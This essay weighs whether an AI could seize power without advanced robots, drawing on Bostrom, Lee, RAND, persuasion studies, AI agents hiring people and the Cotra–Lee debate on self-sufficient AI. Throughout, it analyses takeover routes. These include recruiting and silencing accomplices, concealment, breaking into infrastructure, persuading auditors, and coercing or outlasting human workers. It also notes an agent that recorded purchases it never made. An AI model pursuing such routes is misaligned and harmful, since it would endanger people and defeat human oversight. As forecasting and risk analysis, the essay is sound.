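The older version of the argument relies on superior intelligence instead of numbers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Cold Takes lists them as improving AI itself, breaking into software, manipulating people, making money, planning, and inventing weapons. None of these abilities is physical, although someone would have to build the weapons.

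Bostrom said little about how a takeover would work. He advised readers to avoid "fixating too much on the concrete details", because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. This makes the argument hard for experts to assess, because a roboticist or a biologist who shows that one plan would fail has ruled out only that plan.

Superior intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI would have a workable plan for gaining power without robots. Chess programs are often cited as a model for AI's future superiority, since the best of them beat every human player, and we can know they will win without predicting their moves. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. If it started with only a king, it would lose to any decent player, however far ahead it could calculate.

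In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from history that rulers have gained power by getting other people to act for them. An emperor doesn't have to be stronger than his soldiers, and he can govern provinces he has never visited by sending letters. This is a good reason to reject the idea that power requires a strong body, or even physical presence where one's orders take effect.

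However, most rulers started with more than words. They rose through armies, parties or royal families, whose members were already used to obeying somebody. They could also reward their followers and punish deserters. An AI would have to win control of such an organisation or build one, and people might be much less willing to obey it than a general or a king. Historians and political scientists know more about this than roboticists do.

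### Lee's physicalism

The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied to Bostrom and others in 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He accepted that AI would eventually match or surpass people at cognitive work, and he found it "entirely plausible" that AI would then rapidly improve itself. He doubted that this would give it control of the world, for which it would need manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. He called his alternative *physicalism*: people should make sure that they stay in control of the physical world. (Philosophers of mind use the same word for something else.)

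Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission might make a powerful new weapon possible, but he couldn't build one on his own. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them.

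The example supports Lee's point about control better than his point about help. Szilard prompted an enormous project with a letter, much as Ord's argument would suggest, although he needed Einstein's reputation to do it. Most of the people who worked on the bomb didn't know what they were making, so a large project doesn't need every worker to understand and support its purpose. But they knew they were working for their own government in wartime, and an AI acting against people would lack that authority.

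Lee also argues that human power comes more from specialisation than from individual cleverness. A modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years could not dominate a Neanderthal tribe, because he would starve or be killed before he could make a gun. Modern technology depends on layers of tools, each with its own skilled workers. An AI could know how to do all these jobs and still need people to do them, including the jobs that keep its data centres running.

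Lee's third argument is about trust. Geoffrey Hinton had just told CNN that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. Lee thought it might trick some people into sending money or sharing secrets, but would need co-conspirators willing to help for months or years and hide this from friends and family. He found it hard to imagine how an AI that could never meet anyone in person would inspire such loyalty.

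Lee recommended keeping the computers that run dangerous equipment off the internet and under the control of people on site, and being careful about where to deploy driverless cars, humanoid robots and military drones. He took some comfort from the record of attacks on infrastructure. An expert he consulted named the three most important of the previous 15 years: one slowed Iran's nuclear programme, one cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and one shut an American fuel pipeline for a few days. Lee wrote that such attacks would still be a nuisance rather than an existential threat if they became 100 times more common and ten times more damaging.

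"Nuisance" is too mild a word. Three attacks in 15 years, multiplied by 100, is 20 a year, so a blackout affecting two million people or a month-long fuel shortage would happen somewhere every two or three weeks. That falls far short of AI taking over the world, but it would be grave harm and require no robots. Jones's warning that breaking one link can disable a whole chain applies here, as does Lee's advice about keeping equipment offline.

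Robotics matters much more on Lee's view than on Karnofsky's. Lee thinks capable robots would make a takeover more plausible, and in 2023 he expected them to take decades to develop. Someone who agrees with him should treat Brooks's forecast about robot hands as a reason to think takeover is unlikely before 2036. The forecast would tell someone who agrees with Karnofsky little, because human allies could do the physical work for an AI.

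### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They examined whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

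They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. They thought disease and deliberate changes to the climate could in principle kill everyone, but either would be immensely difficult to bring about and neither could happen by accident. AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems
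- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on once there were no people to support it.

Only the second and fourth of these directly concern machines, and an AI may be able to achieve the second by breaking into existing systems. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity might not cause extinction, because more than 800,000 people would survive and could eventually repopulate the world. The study therefore offers little reassurance about lesser catastrophes. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND said AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

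The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about 0.01%. Once AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else.

The group is right that control and extinction are different things, but Rotterdam is a poor example of how an AI could gain power without robots. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, with soldiers and aircraft ready to do more damage. To make a country surrender, an AI would first need comparable force, or a convincing appearance of it.

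The Observatory's other objection concerns robotics. RAND's full report assumed that AI could carry out the disease scenario only if "generally capable robots" were common. The Observatory replied that AI could hire people or persuade them to do the work. If so, a roboticist's forecast would affect the probability of this scenario much less than RAND supposed. Another RAND paper warns that combining AGI with agile, dexterous robots that carry their own computers could create a "systemic vulnerability". Both claims may be true, since robots could add to a danger that exists without them.

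### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI is now better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in a short text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers compared each effect with that of a neutral chat on another topic.

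| Human persuaders | What the researchers measured | Effect of the humans | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | 8.3 points | 12.9 points |
| Professional canvassers | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | 6.9 points | 12.8 points |
| Professional canvassers | Pence donated to charity from a £1 bonus | 6.6p | 21.3p |

AI did better mainly because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

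The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

An AI company that wanted to influence its users secretly would face a different problem, because most people don't ask a chatbot to debate politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then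 had one openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero and only a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

One reason is that the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than the others, so a passing mention itself seems to persuade people only weakly. Users of the covert version also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

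The comparison of 21 points with 1 exaggerates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. If that effect faded as much as the opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where about 14% of the original change remained, about 3 points would be left after several months. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different countries and issues.

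Neither study tests what Lee thought an AI would need. The participants gave only an opinion or part of a £1 bonus. Nobody asked them to break the law, keep a secret or go on helping for a year. Recruiting accomplices might be much harder than changing opinions, although an AI with months to work on someone could build a relationship that isn't possible in a 14-minute chat.

The average effect is also the wrong measure for recruitment. An election campaign has to persuade millions of voters, but a conspiracy may need only a few dozen people. An AI that talked to 100 million people and won over one in a million would have 100 helpers, though its average effect would be far too small for any experiment to detect.

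But more helpers make a secret harder to keep. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance every month of telling somebody who reports it. The secret then has about an even chance of lasting two years with three helpers, and less than a 1% chance with 20. The monthly figure is invented, and people who don't know what they are part of have less to reveal, but the calculation shows why Lee was right to ask for more than persuasion.

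The experiments are more relevant to a single, quick decision. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could influence the people who audit them. An auditor would have to stay persuaded only until they approved a dangerous system, not for years. But auditors are probably warier than survey participants, and nobody in these experiments was trained to resist persuasion.

### AI agents that hire people

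An AI may be able to pay people to do physical work for it, even if they have no loyalty to it. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, and it now claims more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

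Most of the site's early activity was less impressive. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, about a third, though a person may have been behind some of these. The jobs had attracted 50,953 applications, so plenty of people were willing to work. But of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hire. More than nine in ten of the listed jobs were open to remote workers, even though the site's selling point is people's physical presence.

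The headline numbers may also mislead. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, but it was probably counting places for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 jobs offering 12,049 places, and the site's homepage gave that same number as its count of jobs. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that researchers need to repeat such measurements on other platforms and over longer periods before generalising.

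Better evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the agent running its Swedish café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Another agent hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. The shop workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. They therefore agreed to work for an ordinary company with an AI manager, which is much easier to accept than working for an AI with no person backing it.

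The café's AI manager, Mona, sometimes directed physical work badly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The staff were supplying common sense as well as physical labor. An AI with a harmful plan would also need helpers who could correct its mistakes, and those helpers may understand the plan well enough to object to it.

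An AI that needed difficult physical work would have to hire people who already knew how to do it, since in the laboratory trial with novices, AI advice did not turn them into competent technicians. Managing many people at once is also difficult. When about 25 journalists sent requests to one of Andon Labs' agents at the same time, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Both weaknesses have little to do with robots and may well disappear as models improve.

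### Which steps a roboticist can judge

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists what would have to improve: long-term planning, concealment, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list doesn't include a robot body, and most of the steps in the arguments above don't involve one either.

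| Step | Does it require better robots? | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Running millions of copies | No | AI researchers and chip engineers |
| Earning money and hiring people for ordinary jobs | No | Economists and people who run labour markets |
| Breaking into computers that control machines | No | Security researchers |
| Doing physical harm with those machines | Sometimes | Engineers who run the machines, and roboticists |
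| Winning accomplices and keeping them quiet | No | Psychologists and investigators of organised crime |
| Gaining control of an army or a government | No | Political scientists and historians |
| Replacing human helpers with machines | Yes | Roboticists |

A roboticist can say a good deal about the fourth and seventh rows. For example, today's humanoids struggle to open doors or handle unfamiliar objects, and their batteries run out quickly, which would limit the damage somebody could do by taking control of a thousand of them. A roboticist could also say how soon those limits might change.

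Drones and driverless vehicles don't need hands. Rivière and Denain found that robots have made much more progress at moving around than at handling things, so Brooks's doubts about robot hands give little reason to worry less about armed drones. People who design and defend such vehicles are better guides to that risk, and Lee's advice to keep people in control of them applies however dexterous other robots become.

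## How long would AI depend on human workers?

An AI that had gained power with human help would still need people to run its power stations and repair its computers until machines could do that work. Roboticists know more about when machines might be able to do it than about any other step towards AI takeover.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (January 2026) proposed complete independence from people as a milestone for forecasters. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain it, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

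Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI, writing in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". Readers interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently, but they can easily picture a world in which everyone has died and the machines keep running. The milestone also relates directly to human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

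The definition requires AI to be doing the work, not just capable of it. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI might not survive without those people. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay the industry by more than a couple of years. Brooks expects adoption to take decades, so he would presumably disagree.

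She thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that by March she wrote that she had underestimated AI's capabilities, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. That is a reason to expect AI to handle the cognitive part of the job sooner, but it has little bearing on when AI could run mines and power lines without human workers.

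### From a failed server to a fallen power line

Self-sufficient AI would have to take over at least the following work.

| Part of the supply chain | Work that people do now |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Running power stations, repairing lines, building new stations |
| Chips | Mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers, operating and mending the machines that etch them |
| Data centres | Constructing the buildings, replacing failed servers, cleaning and laying fibre-optic cable |
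| Transport | Driving lorries, loading and unloading them |
| Robots | Making robots, repairing them, fetching the ones that break down |

Hardware fails constantly at this scale. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a training run at Meta on 100,000 chips would suffer a failure about every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. In a smaller run, 78% of interruptions came from hardware, and faulty memory on the chips was the commonest cause. A server with that fault might pass through these stages:

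1. Software finds the faulty server, removes it from the job and gives its work to a spare. Nobody has to do anything.
2. A technician goes to the rack to repair it, usually within days, or within hours if the fault is urgent.
3. If the technician can't fix it, the manufacturer has to. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed the vendor. On the computing cluster described in *SIGMA* (2025), the main limit on repair time was the schedule of the outside firm that serviced the chips.
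4. Warehouse staff and drivers deliver a replacement.
5. The replacement has to come from a chip factory, which depends on its own suppliers of machines, wafers and chemicals.

If 5% of servers failed every month and nobody repaired any, half would be gone after about 14 months. At 2% a month, that would take nearly three years. An AI could therefore keep running for a while without technicians if it had electricity.

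Electricity depends on people who work outdoors. When a line comes down, a crew drives to the site, disconnects or earths the line, and climbs the poles or goes up in a truck-mounted bucket, according to College Board's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says these crews work with high voltages, often at great heights, and that many workers learned the job as apprentices. The United States had 127,400 of these workers in 2024, and O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* gives an official projection of 135,800 by 2034. That projection shows no sign of robots taking over the job, though such projections are a poor guide to breakthroughs.

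Robots have a better chance inside the data centre. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how Microsoft technicians repair a faulty network link. They first unplug the transceiver (which converts between electrical and optical signals), wait a few seconds and plug it back in, which is surprisingly effective. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre. After that they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

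The Microsoft team built one robot that unplugs transceivers and another that cleans them. The cleaning robot inspects a cable with eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and signals for human help if it can't clean the parts. In 2024, Hong and colleagues still thought a data centre with fully automatic repairs was "many years away". *Autonomous Datacenter Operations*, a white paper from 2020, predicted that robots would be able to do nearly all the physical work in data centres within 20 years, or by about 2040.

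Hong and colleagues don't think humanoids or hand-like grippers suit most of this work. The cables are so tightly packed that technicians struggle to get a finger between them, and a narrow gripper does better. The team's other main difficulty was the variety of parts, including dozens of transceiver designs, which they suggest manufacturers could reduce. Brooks's forecast about robot hands is therefore weak evidence about when robots will take over data-centre repairs. It matters more for power lines and mines, where nobody can redesign the surroundings as completely.

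Robots also break down. Even a design for data centres in orbit, where technicians can't easily go, still involves people. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists "robots that can recover other robots" among the inventions still required, and includes technical staff in its plans for the largest sites.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra repeated that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who argued in 2023 that a hostile AI would lack the means to control the physical world, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that AI would never become self-sufficient.

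Lee relied mainly on his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's delivery robots, four-mile-an-hour boxes on wheels, take lunch to people at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He could not name a missing technical breakthrough, and suspected that a mixture of reliability, maintenance and thin profits had held them back. He expects humanoids to need another 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities, because companies would then have to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

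Cotra asked whether today's humanoids are of little use because they have bad bodies or bad brains. She leans towards bad brains, as Binder does. If she is right, robots that are nearly useless now could become useful when better AI controls them. Lee had already conceded that AI might have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubted the bodies, partly because of their hands and partly because of their durability. A prototype may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

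Cotra then asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going, but said that repairability might not improve as reliably. If shipments doubled every year from the 15,000 or so humanoids of 2025 and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037. If each robot lasted only a year, the number in use would reach 100 million about a year later, and if each lasted only a week, about six years later. On these assumptions, poor durability delays the build-up surprisingly little, though it makes the robots very expensive to use. The calculation assumes that the trend began with the 15,000 robots of 2025, which is what Cotra and Lee actually disagree about.

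Lee also raised *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this know-how because automating chip production is profitable, and that AI may become so good at learning that it can work out the rest by trial and error. Lee agreed that companies would try, but wasn't sure how much they would gain, since he supposed that chip factories had already automated most of the routine work.

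Lee's thought experiment is a little unfair to Cotra, who expects AI to spend years working in these factories before anyone disappears. But better robot hands would not remove the difficulty it raises, which chip engineers can judge better than roboticists can. Lee said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

Clara Collier, who moderated, asked about the thousands of other products that chip factories and power stations need, many of which would be much less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from a broad mixture of training data. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends heavily on robots coping with objects and places not in their training, which Rivière and Denain identified as the main bottleneck in robotics.

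She also thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to replace human workers without humanoids, by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee conceded that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thought it might need technology that takes decades to develop. A biologist would be better able than a roboticist to judge whether such self-copying machines are feasible.

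Cotra and Lee agreed to watch the number, cost and abilities of humanoids over the next two or three years. Cotra would also like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and to know how much of the work at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, is already automated. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robot control stopped improving. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, since engineers could fit other machines with bigger knobs that those hands could turn.

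If specialised machines spread quickly but companies build few humanoids, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because he expects a specialised machine to do 95% to 99% of a job and a person to bring it parts and repair it. His indicator has moved only a little so far. Agility Robotics announced $300 million in orders for its Digit 5 humanoid in September, but the robot will not launch until 2027 and the company's filings contain important caveats about the buyers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*).

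### How many people, and how skilled

Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful to policymakers than full self-sufficiency. These include how many people an AI population of a given size would need and how skilled those people would have to be. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

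She suggested to Lee that millions of robots and only a few thousand people might sustain an AI civilisation. Lee thought it would take perhaps tens of millions of people, because the tasks left for humans are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be there for about five minutes of an eight-hour shift, and that person can't also splice cables in Norway that day.

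The number of human workers needed also depends on the size of the AI population. Suppose that sustaining today's AI takes 30 million people, and that machines come to do 99% of their work. That leaves 300,000 full-time jobs, but if the AI population has grown a hundredfold, it needs 30 million people again. Each copy could therefore depend on far less human labor while the total number of workers needed stays the same.

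Lee conceded more on skill. He could imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly, a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three further thresholds for any industry:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce at least something with no people at all. Farming is nowhere near this, since tractors and combine harvesters would just sit there.
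- **Parity:** removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output, as it would in a chess team made up of a person and a computer.

She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy. She expects AI production, including chips and power, to get there later, once AI has learned the physical skills and companies have built enough machines for it to operate.

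To be self-sufficient, machines would have to replace what wears out as well as handle production adequately. Suppose chips last six years and factories make as many each year as are already in use. Without people, the factories would need to run at only a sixth of their former output to keep the number of chips steady. An AI population could therefore survive even if it ran the factories very badly. But every essential step would still have to work, because if the AI population could not make one essential chemical, the factories would produce no chips.

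### Does dependence make people safe?

Lee argued against a sudden AI takeover on the grounds that AI needs people to maintain its infrastructure. In his 2023 article for Understanding AI, he wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. Few if any robots could mend an underground cable or replace a server, he wrote, and robots themselves needed people to repair them. He concluded that a takeover would be gradual and last several decades, giving people plenty of time to change course.

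An AI Impacts blog post develops the argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned that a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The post argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably be killing itself too, because its chips would last perhaps five to seven years and making new ones takes local expertise that even other companies find hard to copy. The AI might believe that it could learn these skills, but it couldn't be confident without practice, and people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than one lying about its goals.

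This is a good argument against one scenario, in which an AI with long-term plans kills everybody while it still needs them. A commenter objected that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view. For instance, the AI wouldn't need every skill on the first day. It could use existing chips for years while it learned to make new ones, and it would need far less electricity than people use now. So it might act some time before it was fully self-sufficient, if it was confident it would become so before its machines wore out.

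The point about detection is also weaker if Cotra is right about companies' incentives. An AI wouldn't have to practise in secret if its owners already had it running chip factories and power stations. People would see what it was learning and approve, because it would make commercial sense.

A more basic objection is that an AI can need people without leaving them free. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, which gave the owners a reason to keep those people alive and working, but not to free them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. The post on AI Impacts' blog replies that the AI would have to get workers all over the world to cooperate, which is much harder than winning over a small group it has chosen.

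That reply is strong while AI needs tens of millions of people, who could strike or sabotage the machines, but much weaker if AI needs only a few thousand. Cotra points out that a small number of coerced or willing helpers could then be enough, so she wants to know whether AI would need a million people or a thousand. The danger could therefore rise well before AI can do without human workers entirely.

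Dependence also restrains an AI only if it plans for its own survival and understands what it needs. An AI with a short-term goal might not care what happened to its data centre next year, and one with long-term goals might overestimate its ability to manage alone. According to the post, its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but such an AI would have less reason to seek power. This is a fair point about deliberate takeover, but an AI could still cause a disaster by mistake without wanting power.

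AI's dependence on human workers also doesn't protect anyone from people who misuse AI. Lee expected terrorists, criminals and foreign governments to build AI systems that behave badly because they do what their creators want. A person who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't need the AI to keep running afterward. A small group that uses AI to seize a government already has human helpers and can keep paying the workers the AI depends on.

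### What a robotics forecast would change

Suppose a forecaster agrees with Cotra and gives self-sufficient AI a 60% chance by 2036, with 50 percentage points from robots and 10 from stranger technologies. If a roboticist persuades her that machines are unlikely to be repairing power lines, working in mines and fixing each other by then, and she cuts the 50 points by three quarters, her total falls to 22.5%. She should also lower her probability that an AI deliberately kills everyone before 2036, at least if she thinks such an AI would wait until it could survive without humans.

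She has much less reason to change her estimate for an AI that takes control and keeps people working, or for a dictator who uses AI to stay in power. For those outcomes she would want to know how many workers the AI needs and how easy they are to replace or coerce. A roboticist could help with the first question by saying which jobs specialised machines will be able to do, even if a machine that can do all of them is decades away.

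Slow robotics could also affect how an AI behaves while it still needs human workers. If it expected to need them for another thirty years, it would have reason to cooperate with them, but also to make sure they could not stop working. If it expected capable robots in two years, it might simply wait. Its behaviour would depend on its own forecast of robotics, which could be wrong.
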